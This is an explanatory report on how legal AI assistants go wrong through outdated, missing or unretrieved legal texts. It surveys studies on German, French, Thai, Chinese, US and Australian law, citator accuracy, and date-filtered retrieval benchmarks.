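Legislatures rarely reissue a whole statute when they change it. Instead, they pass an amending act with instructions such as replacing "3,000 euros" with "5,000 euros" in a particular section. Someone then has to apply these instructions to the earlier text to produce a consolidated version, which is what most readers and databases use. Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, stresses that whoever does this must apply the changes exactly as written, without interpreting them.

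The German government's website offers consolidated federal statutes, but these have no official legal authority. The authoritative texts are the amendments, which appear in the Federal Law Gazette. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the consolidated statutes can diverge from the amendments.

Legal databases can lag behind changes in the law. A German act on data protection in telecommunications took effect on 14 May 2024 but was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025. Errors can also arise when an amendment takes effect from a date before its publication. The researchers' daily copies of the website do not reflect the earlier date, so a database built from them would show the old rule as valid for days when the new one legally applied.

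Amendments also build on each other. In an example adapted from the Criminal Code, the authorities prosecute property damage only if the victim files a complaint. A first amendment adds a sentence making prosecution automatic above 10,000 euros. A second extends that sentence to damage affecting public infrastructure. If an editor misses the first amendment, the second refers to a sentence that is missing from the database, and the error may carry into every later change.

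Outdated law can mislead a court as well as a member of the public. In October 2019 a German administrative court prohibited evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. It based the ruling on noise limits that a more generous regulation had replaced two years earlier. Prior and colleagues do not trace this mistake to a database.

### Can a model do the consolidation?

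Because official texts arrive late, developers may want a language model to apply the amendments. Prior and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 908 amendments to four German codes from 2019 to 2025. They gave the model each old provision and its amendment, then compared the result with the text on the government's website, counting it as exact only if every visible character matched. They also tested 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.8 amendments one after another.

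| Code | Single amendments | Exact | Chains | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 177 | 59% | 9 | 56% |
| Criminal Code | 162 | 76% | 28 | 29% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 53% | 37 | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30% | 43 | 2% |
| All four | 908 | 50% | 117 | 21% |

The overall result for chains is roughly what one would expect if each step had an even chance of going wrong. Automatic measures hid the problem almost completely, with the model's texts scoring as 93% to 99% similar to the correct ones. Changing one word can change a statute's meaning while barely affecting these scores.

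A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact results. In 36, the error changed the substance of the section, such as a threshold or an exception. Another 12 had more serious errors, a category that includes confusing "may" with "must" or "and" with "or". Most of the other errors were cosmetic or technical. If this sample is typical, about a quarter of all the single amendments had a substantive error. Most errors would have been quick to correct once someone noticed them.

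The figures partly reflect the quality of the data, not just the model's ability. The gazette appears as multi-column PDFs, and software often garbled the text while extracting it. Prior and colleagues blame this for much of the poor result on income tax. They also had to assemble the history of each code themselves, so some of the "correct" versions may have been wrong. A current frontier model would probably do better than GPT-4.1-mini, but it would still have to work from the same files.

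Earlier projects suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how well the source files are structured. Prior and colleagues report that a Japanese system from 2008, which used sixteen fixed text patterns and no language model, reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files. A Greek system working from inconsistent PDFs reached only 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. Legislatures could prevent many of these errors by publishing amendments in a structured format.

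Some developers avoid full consolidation and keep only a record of which provision replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes such a record for Indian rules on rooftop solar power, which had no consolidated version. An AI system extracted 186 links from 111 documents, each between an older clause and the one that changed it. The authors checked a random sample of 34 links and found that 25 were correct, 4 gave the wrong type of change, and 5 recorded a change that had not been made. The record also had no link for 3 of the 14 replaced clauses that they later used in a test.

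A false link can mark a valid clause as outdated, and a missing link leaves an outdated clause marked as valid. The sample was small and the people checking it were not lawyers, so the rates are only a rough guide. Shah and colleagues could not estimate how many links were missing from the whole record, because they checked only the links that the system had reported.

### Past versions in Germany and the United States

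German criminal courts must compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient one. Developers can obtain the older text more easily in some countries than in others.

The United States publishes official compilations of its federal statutes, including past versions. Germany had no official equivalent when *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) compared the two countries, and Prior and colleagues found the same gap in 2025. The German government's website provides nearly all federal legislation as structured files, but only in the latest version.

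The older German texts are privately held. The leading commercial provider, juris, told researchers that its database contains every federal statute and regulation since spring 1990. It supplied the texts for *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), but the researchers were not allowed to publish them with their results. Such restrictions make it hard for outsiders to check a collection or build on it.

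The privately run website buzer.de is a free alternative, with unofficial consolidated versions from 2006 onwards. Prior and colleagues used it for *Asking For An Old Friend*, their 2026 test of questions that depend on a date. A developer who needs an earlier text and has no licence must reconstruct it from gazettes that go back to 1949, a task that GPT-4.1-mini often failed.

### How accurate are citators?

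Editors at the main commercial citators read new decisions and label how each one treats the earlier cases it cites. Readers see the result as coloured flags. An assistant that checks its citations against a citator therefore depends on the editors' judgment.

In the best-known test of that judgment, from 2018, law librarian Paul Hellyer compared the citators Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters) and BCite (Bloomberg). According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), Hellyer took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984, collected 357 later citations to them that at least one citator had labelled as negative, and read the citing opinions to check the labels.

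All three citators labelled the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 instances (15%), and they gave the same type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that, by Hellyer's own reading, Shepard's failed in 33% of instances, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. A citator failed if it left out the negative treatment, labelled it as neutral or positive, or described it incorrectly.

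Most of the citators' errors were in describing what a later court had done. LLRX's review of the study, *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), reports that the citators usually found the later decision and that the ones they missed were unpublished. Some of the wrong descriptions were serious. Each citator gave a milder label than "overruled" to at least one of the four cases in Hellyer's data that the US Supreme Court had overruled, and one citator did so for three. Hellyer also found that such a mistake can lead to further errors in the labels of related cases.

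Hellyer looked only at citations that at least one citator had labelled as negative, so these failure rates do not mean that a third of the cases without a warning flag are bad law. The sample leaves out routine citations, which would lower the rates, and negative treatment that all three citators missed, which would raise them. It also covers old cases from a single court, and the vendors disputed some of the findings.

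Many of the labels in dispute were mild. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused Hellyer's judgments for 239 of the citations. A later court had overruled or reversed the earlier case, or recognised that another court had done so, in only 30 of these. In 156, the later court had limited or distinguished the earlier case. Distinguishing a case usually means finding that it does not fit the new facts, and lawyers can often still rely on the case afterwards.

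LexisNexis (2026) claims from its own comparison of 1,000 cases that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed or overruled cases at nearly identical rates. That is reassuring about consistency in the most serious cases, but the two services could still miss different cases, or both miss the same ones.

The search results of the two services also differ. In 2013 the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart compared the later cases that KeyCite and Shepard's returned for points of law in 90 decisions. Only 33% of the results overlapped. Of the Shepard's results, 42% were relevant cases that KeyCite did not return, and 31% of KeyCite's results were relevant cases missing from Shepard's. Filevine, which sells a rival citator, cites both this study and Hellyer's as reasons to try its product. Both studies predate the current versions of the services, so the rates may have changed.

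Replacing the editors with language models would not remove the errors. Demir and Canbaz gave several models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case and asked them to label the treatment. With five broad labels, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.1% right, but it recognised only 21 of the 30 times the earlier case had lost its authority. With 16 detailed labels, the best result was 67.7%, from GPT-5-mini. These were small or mid-sized models from 2025, but their task was easier than that of a working citator, which must also find the right paragraph.

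A citator that follows only citations will miss some conflicts between cases, even if it interprets every citation correctly. For example, if a 2005 decision contradicts one from 1985 without citing it, the citator won't flag the conflict. Filevine's product manager, John Rizner, gives this as a reason for adding a search for similar reasoning to the company's own citator.

### Decisions that never reach the database

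Most decisions of the US federal appeals courts are "unpublished", which means that the court does not treat them as precedent. Despite the name, many are publicly available, though they usually contain only brief reasoning. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) found that federal judges had resolved more than 87% of appeals with unpublished decisions over the previous five years. The share was already 83.5% in fiscal year 2007, according to Access to Law's *Legal Information Report 2007-1* (2007).

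*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) found that in most regional appeals courts, at least 25% of the decisions on the merits that the court itself reported never reached Westlaw or Lexis. Bloomberg Law had similar gaps. Scholars had widely assumed that the commercial databases held nearly all new unpublished decisions, which lawyers have been free to cite since a rule change took effect in 2007.

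*Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit*, a response to McAlister's article, points out that McAlister estimated the gap from the courts' summary statistics and left out the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court. The first limitation matters more for anyone building a database, because summary statistics do not identify the missing decisions.

The gaps are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. McAlister (2023) reports that thousands of decisions each year in appeals by people without a lawyer are unavailable on the courts' free websites, and so never enter commercial databases. A question-answering system for the public would therefore have less material on the kind of case many of its users have.

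Database coverage of the trial courts depends partly on how judges label their decisions. A federal district judge can designate an opinion as "published" or as a "written opinion", and opinions with either label can appear on Westlaw. According to a review in Jotwell, other reasoned decisions may be available only on expensive services or on PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, which charges fees and has limited search functions. The legal scholar Elizabeth McCuskey calls these decisions "submerged precedent".

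The missing decisions can distort the picture of what courts usually do. McCuskey measured how often federal courts sent one type of case, in which a state-law claim raises a federal issue, back to state court. The rate was 62% in the usual sources but 76% in rulings taken directly from court files, according to another Jotwell review. District court decisions do not bind other courts, so lawyers may not miss a binding rule because of this gap. But a lawyer who asks an assistant for the odds of staying in federal court could get an overly optimistic answer, even if the assistant reads every case in its database correctly.

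Free collections have further gaps. CourtListener, a public archive run by a nonprofit, is an obvious starting point for anyone building a new legal assistant. Access to Law's *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* found CourtListener's collection of recent district court decisions too incomplete for a survey of how judges cite cases. When Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener in August 2025 for the citing decisions in 329 of Hellyer's examples, they obtained the full text for only 239 (73%).

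Some of those 90 failures may not be coverage gaps. CourtListener lacked some of the decisions, but others had only a LexisNexis citation number. If a free archive has a decision's text but not that number, a search for the citation will fail. Courts reinforce this dependence on private companies. Access to Law counted roughly two thousand federal appeals decisions in 2025 that cited cases by Westlaw's numbers.

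New companies can fill some of these gaps by buying data. Filevine combines CourtListener's cases with licensed material that supplies missing citations and page numbers. But when it promoted its citator in September 2026, its collection did not yet include statutes or regulations. A lawyer could use the citator to check whether later courts had undermined a decision, but would need another source to check whether a legislature had changed the law the decision relied on.

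## What happens when the database supplies law from the wrong date?

A legal assistant can mistakenly apply a repealed or outdated rule to events that happened after the law changed, or apply the current rule to events that happened before the change. An out-of-date database leads to the first error, and more than a third of the stored Vietnamese answers described above cite law that is no longer in force. Even a database that is updated every day can lead to the second error if each update overwrites the old text.

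### Two German examples

The 2026 study *Asking For An Old Friend*, by Prior and colleagues, includes a case of each kind. In the first, a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 to leave their home and can't find another. Ten days later the tenant emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects it because it is not a letter signed by hand.

Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets the form for such objections. Until the end of 2024 it required written form, which means a handwritten signature, so the landlord would have been right. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form, which means a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email qualifies, so the objection is valid. An assistant working from a 2024 copy of the code would tell the tenant that it was invalid.

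In the second case, a police officer stops a motorist on 3 March 2017, notices a smell of alcohol and slurred speech, and orders a blood test. A judge is on duty, but the officer decides not to ask for an order. At that time, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure left the decision to a judge unless waiting would endanger the investigation, so the officer's order was unlawful. An exception for drink-driving and some other traffic offences took effect on 24 August 2017. An assistant working from the current code would conclude that the officer acted lawfully.

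A general preference for the newest text would help the tenant but mislead the motorist. In either case, the wrong answer would cite the right section of the right code, and a reader who opened the stored source would find that it supported the answer.

### How models did on dated questions

Prior and colleagues tested five models on 312 questions about six German statutes. Two of the models, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered 115 questions on law that had changed after 1 November 2024, too late to be in their training data. Three newer models answered the other 197, which had to be answered under an older version of the law. Of these, 84 also required the model to combine several provisions. One concerns an auditor whose careless work in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million at the time, but under the current cap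 of €1.5 million the company could recover the full loss.

Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with two date-filtered retrieval methods. In both methods, a program extracted the date from the question and removed every version of the law that was not in force then. The model then named the statute that applied. One method searched that statute by comparing embeddings, while the other showed the model the table of contents and let it choose sections. The two methods performed about equally well overall.

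Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks for their conclusion and, in the last column, for their reasoning. The filtered results come from the system that compared embeddings.

| Questions and model | Memory only | Web search | Date-filtered | Date-filtered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 50% |
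| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 51% |
| Older law, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 45% |
| Older law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 53% |
| Older law, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 34% |
| Older law, several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 18% |
| Older law, several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 29% |
| Older law, several provisions, DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 7% |

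On questions about recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the correct conclusion 24% of the time without sources and 87% of the time with date-filtered retrieval. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 24% is worse than guessing. Part of the reason is that the model declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions. The researchers also chose questions on which the old rule gives the wrong answer, so a model that has learned the old rule well will do badly. ChatGPT-5.1 answered every question without sources and got 40% of the conclusions right, but none of those answers got full marks for reasoning.

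Even with the right versions available, only 51% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers had fully correct reasoning. Only 70% got full marks for applying the right version, although the filter had removed all the others. In the remaining answers, the search presumably missed the provision or the model relied on its training data instead. Reasoning was weakest when a question involved several provisions. A lawyer who has to defend the conclusion in court would need to redo much of the reasoning.

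### The trouble with web search

Web search was less reliable than the filtered database. It helped both Claude models a good deal, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse on older law with web search than without it.

Web search also worked less well the further back the question went. Prior and colleagues split the questions about older law at 30 October 2014. With web search, questions about the later period scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. No other setting showed a significant difference. The researchers infer that search engines favour recent pages and so return current law even when the question is about the past. The gap could also arise because old statutory texts are harder to find online.

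The way models search may add to the problem. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that models running their own searches on Chinese law rarely put a date in their queries, and that web results often cut provisions short or mixed them with commentary. In their example, a criminal case from 2010, the 2009 and 2023 texts of an article on probation lead to opposite conclusions.

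### What the German test leaves open

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the date filter, because the models in the filtered settings also had a curated collection of statutes. Prior and colleagues switched off the filter for some questions and report a "substantial drop in accuracy", but they give no figure.

The questions were also easier to date than many real ones. Gemini 3 Pro generated them, and each gives the date of the events in a form that a simple text pattern can find. Such a filter would find no date if a client wrote only "shortly before I moved out". Legal experts rejected 385 of the 697 generated questions, some because the answer was the same under both versions of the law, so the test can't show how often the date changes the answer in everyday practice.

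All five models are now old. A newer model would have learned the 2025 tenancy rule in training, but it would have the same trouble with amendments made after that training ended.

### Databases that hold only current law

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) measures more directly how the version of a law given to a model affects its answers, using French tax law. Parliament amends the tax code every year. The standard rate of corporate tax, set by Article 219, fell in stages from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, where it has remained. A database of current law contains only the 25% version, so it lacks the text needed to answer a question about the 2018 rate. When the researchers asked a model for that rate, it answered 25% both from memory and when given the current text.

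Their test has 209 questions, each asking for a figure from a past version of one of 33 articles. Eleven models answered from memory, then with the current text of the correct article, and then with a search system that had to find both the article and the version for the date in question. A program checked whether each answer named the right article and gave the right figure. The researchers did not use a model as the grader because it might share the bias towards current law.

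The models answered 3.0% of the questions correctly from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% with the dated versions. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge that the first two figures are low largely because of how they chose the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered correctly in four attempts from memory. They also dropped questions whose answer still appears in the current text, with one exception, so a database without the right version will fail on those that remain.

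The 98.3% is more informative. All eleven models, including fairly small ones, scored above 95% once the system supplied the right version, so models have little trouble reading a figure from an old text. But the task was simple, since each question asks for a single number and 175 of the 209 name the article. When Prior and colleagues asked for legal reasoning about a set of facts, about half or more of the reasoning was still flawed with date-filtered retrieval.

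The French collection also contains provisions that Parliament has passed but that take effect later, some as late as 2031. If a database stores them without their dates, an assistant could apply future law to a present question. Cymbler and colleagues describe this risk but did not test it.

### How much does the wrong version cost?

The French questions are the worst case, because the current text almost never contains the answer. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts in real disputes and found that 51% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The share was 67% for the Supreme Court.

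The test cases come from 1,670 decisions. In one, an insured woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the law's list of heirs did not include siblings. The legislature added siblings in 2015, so a model that applies the current text would wrongly award her the money.

Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each case twice, once with the provisions the court had relied on as they stood on the day of the decision and once with the current versions. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar exam's marking scheme.

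| Change since the decision | Cases | Average points lost with current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Change to the rule at issue | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

Across all the amended provisions, the loss was 0.25 points, and it came entirely from amendments that changed the rule at issue. Even a small edit can change a rule. The Bankruptcy Act once protected good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". An amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", and buyers lost their protection against section 114. By contrast, the family code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it equally between the spouses, which leaves the result the same. A developer therefore can't tell whether an old version is safe to use by how similar it looks to the new one.

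The repeal figure measures something slightly different. A repealed provision has no current text, so the models had to do without it.

These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, and the wrong version seldom changed the verdict. On amended law, 57.6% of answers agreed with the court when the models read the current text, compared with 59.2% when they read the text in force at the relevant date. Most of the loss was in the quality of the reasoning. The models also cited nearly the same provisions with either version. Where the rule had changed, the overlap between their citations and the court's fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer cites the right section would miss nearly all of these errors.

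In a further test, the models had to search for the law themselves. Replacing the current collection with one filtered to the date of the decision raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The gains were smaller than when the models received the provisions directly, because the search found the court's provisions only 48% of the time, even in the date-filtered collection. Models that rarely searched gained nothing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise developers to keep repealed provisions searchable.

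The strongest of the thirteen models lost 1.35 points, the most of any, when it had only current law in cases involving repealed provisions. The researchers conclude that the penalty will grow as models improve, but they did not test this on the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 when it could search the law in force at the time and 7.40 from memory alone, but they never tested it with the current text instead. A model that scores this well on Thai law from memory might detect that a text has the wrong date. It might also follow the text over its memory, because outdated documents can overturn answers that a model had right, according to research summarised by Shah and colleagues.

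### Which date counts?

A date filter helps only if it uses the right date. *NitiBench+* uses the day of the court's decision, but courts often apply the law that was in force when the events took place. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, chosen so that half applied the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, and half applied the statutes it had replaced. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016, for example, may need the older law, which a filter set to the date of the judgment would remove.

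Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, without a database, and asked which provisions applied. They took all the provisions that the model or the court named and calculated the share that both named in the same version. All nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when the older law did. Citing the Civil Code in place of an older statute accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model.

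The models failed to apply the law even though they could usually answer direct questions about it. They correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and they answered more than 80% of the questions about the transition rules correctly. Adding a short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law applies to the past raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to about 11%.

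Sometimes neither the date of the judgment nor the date of the events is enough to determine which law applies. China's Supreme People's Court allows judges to apply the Civil Code to earlier events in some situations, such as when it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. Similarly, German criminal courts apply whichever law is more lenient. A filter that returns only the law in force at the time of the events would leave out the newer text in both situations, so the assistant needs both versions and the rule for choosing between them.

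### An overruled standard in a valid case

Statutes at least have dates on which they start and stop applying. A court decision stays in the database after a later court rejects its reasoning, and so do the other decisions that describe it. The Lexis+ AI answer on abortion, discussed earlier, shows how an assistant can pick up an overruled rule from one of those other decisions.

The assistant took *Casey*'s "undue burden" standard from *Reynolds*, a valid decision that describes it. Since the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, courts have applied rational basis review, which is far easier for a state to satisfy. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. They tried this question before registering their test set, so their published error rates exclude the answer.

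Finding the newer decision doesn't always prevent the error. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching a car for the driver's documents as good law. It took the rule from *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned that rule. It also described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land, citing the judgment in which the state's supreme court struck the ban down. Ask Practical Law AI gave the undue burden standard too, although all three articles it cited discuss the reversal of *Casey*. In each of these examples, the database was current and the search found a source with the correct information, so the model probably caused the error.

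### Overruled rules without a citation

Westlaw's assistant, as noted earlier, repeatedly stated overruled rules without citing the cases behind them. One example concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a request for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. The assistant stated the doctrine correctly, with a citation, but then added an exception, without a source, for cases in which the facts supporting the equitable claim turn out to be unproven. Magesh and colleagues found the exception's wording in a search result listed below the answer. It came from a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision, which the state's supreme court had overruled on that point in 2004.

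A validity flag on the cited case catches neither kind of error. The flag on *Reynolds* shows only how later courts have treated *Reynolds*, so it can't warn the reader about *Casey*. The Missouri decision might well have had a red flag, but the sentence that relied on it had no citation, so the reader wouldn't have seen the flag there. To catch these errors, someone has to check whether courts still follow the rule stated in the answer.

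A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point that matters to the reader.

A language model could do some of this checking by reading later decisions, but models from 2025 were unreliable at it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier ones and asked which cases each had overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete answer for 73% of the 236 decisions, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. GPT-5 gave complete answers for 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of the 17 from before 1882. Current models would probably do better. However, an assistant in ordinary use would first have to find the overruling decision, which these models received with the question.

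A database record that wrongly lists a source as still in force can also make an automated checker miss outdated citations. In an experiment with internet standards, Shah and colleagues gave four models summaries of old standards and their replacements, then asked them to review answers that cited the old ones. With only the summaries, GPT-5.5 recognised 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a faulty record that listed the old standards as still in force, it recognised only 9.

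## What happens when the governing text is missing or not found?

An assistant can answer wrongly because it retrieves a repealed or overruled text, or because the governing text never reaches the model. The second problem occurs when the knowledge base lacks the text (a coverage gap), as with court decisions that never enter commercial databases, or when the retriever fails to find it (a retrieval miss).

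The user can't tell whether the governing text is missing from the database or the search failed to find it, because the assistant lists only the sources it retrieved. A similarity search makes both faults harder to notice because it returns the passages closest to the question even if none of them is relevant. The list of sources therefore looks much the same whether or not it includes the right text.

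Filters can make it even harder to tell whether a text is missing or just wasn't found. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe DeepKnown, their company's Chinese assistant for questions about government notices and subsidy rules. Before ranking documents, it removes those that are no longer in force or that apply to another city or kind of applicant. If a document is labelled with the wrong city, the filter can remove it from the searches where it matters, whereas without the filter it might only have ranked lower. To limit this risk, DeepKnown excludes a document only if the label has a high confidence score, and it relaxes the filters one by one if too little remains.

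A system can also drop files when it loads them. Wang and colleagues gave DeepKnown and a rival service the same set of about 73,000 documents, but each system may have automatically excluded a few that it could not read properly. A developer who checked only the list of uploaded files would believe the collection was complete.

### Abstain, remember or substitute

An assistant without the governing text can decline to answer, ideally explaining what is missing. It can answer from the model's memory, which may be right but gives the reader no source. Or it can base its answer on a similar text that does not apply, and cite that text.

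Abstaining is the safest of these responses, but a tool that leaves most questions without a complete answer, as Ask Practical Law AI did in the 2024 test, is not very useful. The third is the most dangerous because it looks like a normal answer.

The rival service in the DeepKnown test was Google's Gemini File Search, which lets developers upload documents and ask questions about them. It scored zero on 15 of 200 questions, although each question had a source document in the collection. Six times it returned nothing, and twice it answered without a citation. The other seven answers were wrong but cited an average of 13 documents. When asked what allowance a district of Shenzhen pays to doctoral graduates of leading universities, the service answered 80,000 yuan instead of the 200,000 set by the rule. The researchers could not see which passages had reached the model, so it is unclear whether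 the figure came from a similar rule or from a misreading of the right one.

DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 88.1 for Google's service. The two products differ in their language models as well as their filters, so the test does not show how much the filters helped. It also reveals little about abstention, because Wang and colleagues used only questions that the collection could answer at least in part. For 13 of the 200 questions, the collection supported only part of the answer, and a good reply had to specify which part was unsupported. DeepKnown got full marks on 11 of these and Google's service on 6.

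### How much depends on the retriever?

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) measured how often a retrieval miss leads to a wrong answer. They split the Criminal Charge Book, a manual published by the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia, into 4,876 passages. They wrote 100 questions on Victorian criminal law and procedure, each with a reference answer and one marked passage that supports it. The questions share as few words as possible with those passages, so a keyword search would do badly.

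They tested every combination of three retrievers and two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The retrievers were embedding models from Google, OpenAI and Isaacus, an Australian legal AI company. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The researchers sorted the errors with a sequence of tests:

1. Do the retrieved passages support the answer? If not, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer is correct.
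2. If they do, does the answer agree with the reference answer? If so, there is no error.
3. If it doesn't, did the retriever find the marked passage? If not, this is a retrieval error. If it did, this is a reasoning error.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second is for GPT-5.2.

| Retriever | Marked passage found | Correct answers | Answers supported by retrieved passages |
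|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 86% | 95%, 93% | 95%, 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 77%, 76% | 96%, 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 75%, 73% | 92%, 82% |

Answers were correct 94% of the time on average with the best retriever, and about 75% with the other two. Changing the language model changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Canadian cases.

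In all six combinations of retriever and model, there were more correct answers than marked passages found. Butler and Butler explain that other passages may also contain the answer. The model might also have already known the law. The results on the 100 questions allow a rough check of these explanations. With OpenAI's retriever, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 questions correctly, but the retriever found the marked passage for only 52, so at least 25 correct answers didn't depend on that passage. Only four of the model's answers lacked support in the retrieved text, so at least 21 correct answers were supported by some other passage. With Google's retriever and GPT-5.2, at least 20 correct answers came without the marked passage, but 18 answers lacked support, so the model's memory could explain most of the difference. A retrieval accuracy of 52% therefore doesn't mean that the model lacked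 the law it needed on the other 48 questions.

Some retrieval misses are hidden because the rule tests for hallucination before it tests for retrieval failure. If the search finds nothing useful and the model answers from memory, the rule counts a hallucination without checking retrieval. This probably happened often with GPT-5.2, whose rate of unsupported answers rose from 3% with the best retriever to 13% and 18% with the others. A developer who looked only at the error labels might replace the language model when the search caused the errors.

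Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes the winning retriever and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have published their data and code, so others can repeat the test. The result also comes from a single manual, and the gap between the retrievers might be smaller with another collection or with questions closer to the wording of the text. Because the marked passage was always in the collection, the test covers cases where the retriever misses the passage but not cases where the collection lacks it.

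### Why searches miss the right text

People rarely describe a problem in the words of the statute. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that South Korea's National Fire Agency had answered on a public petition website. They searched 4,467 provisions for the ones the officials had relied on. A keyword search returned only 23% of the relied-on provisions in its first ten results, and the better of two general-purpose embedding models returned 54%.

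Answers were worse when the search missed the right provisions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an acceptable answer 59% of the time when it received the right provisions, 44% when it received the top five search results, and 25% when it received no provisions. GPT-4o also graded the answers, somewhat more strictly than human reviewers did.

A search can miss the governing text partly because one provision often depends on another. Someone asked, for example, whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a status that can require sprinklers. The fire safety decree defines a windowless storey by comparing its openings with its floor area, but leaves the measurement of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. That decree measures to the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. The question resembles the fire safety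 decree far more than the building decree, so a search can easily find the windowless-storey rule and miss the definition of floor area that decides the answer.

Following the cross-references helps a little. Chae and colleagues moved a provision up the ranking if highly ranked provisions were linked to it. This raised the share of needed provisions in the first ten results from 49% to 53% for the weaker embedding model and from 54% to 55% for the better one. Also training the better model on legal questions raised the share to 58%, which still left out about two in five.

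An assistant also has to identify the legal issue before it can search for the right law. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a consultation system built for a Chinese retrieval competition. One user faces a 10,000-yuan fine over an expired health certificate, has since applied for a new one, and asks if the penalty can be reduced. The answer is in the general law on administrative penalties, which allows lighter penalties in certain circumstances. To find it, the system has to rewrite the question as one about reducing a penalty.

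The competition data contained 1,013 conversations and 17,229 legal articles. Li and colleagues attributed 28% of their system's errors to searches that missed relevant provisions because users' wording differed from that of the statutes. Another 32% came from misunderstanding the conversation, such as misreading a pronoun. The remaining 40% arose when the model wrote the answer, often because it didn't fully address the user's concern. On these figures, 60% of the errors began before the model started writing. The shares are only a rough guide because the researchers do not say how many errors they examined.

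Two steps meant to improve the search also introduced new risks. Rewriting the user's question captured their intent better in 87 of 100 sampled conversations, but it sometimes added assumptions to vague questions and led to provisions that were too specific. Another step discards whole legal codes that seem irrelevant before the search begins. It kept 96% of the relevant codes, but reranking cannot recover articles from the 4% it discarded.

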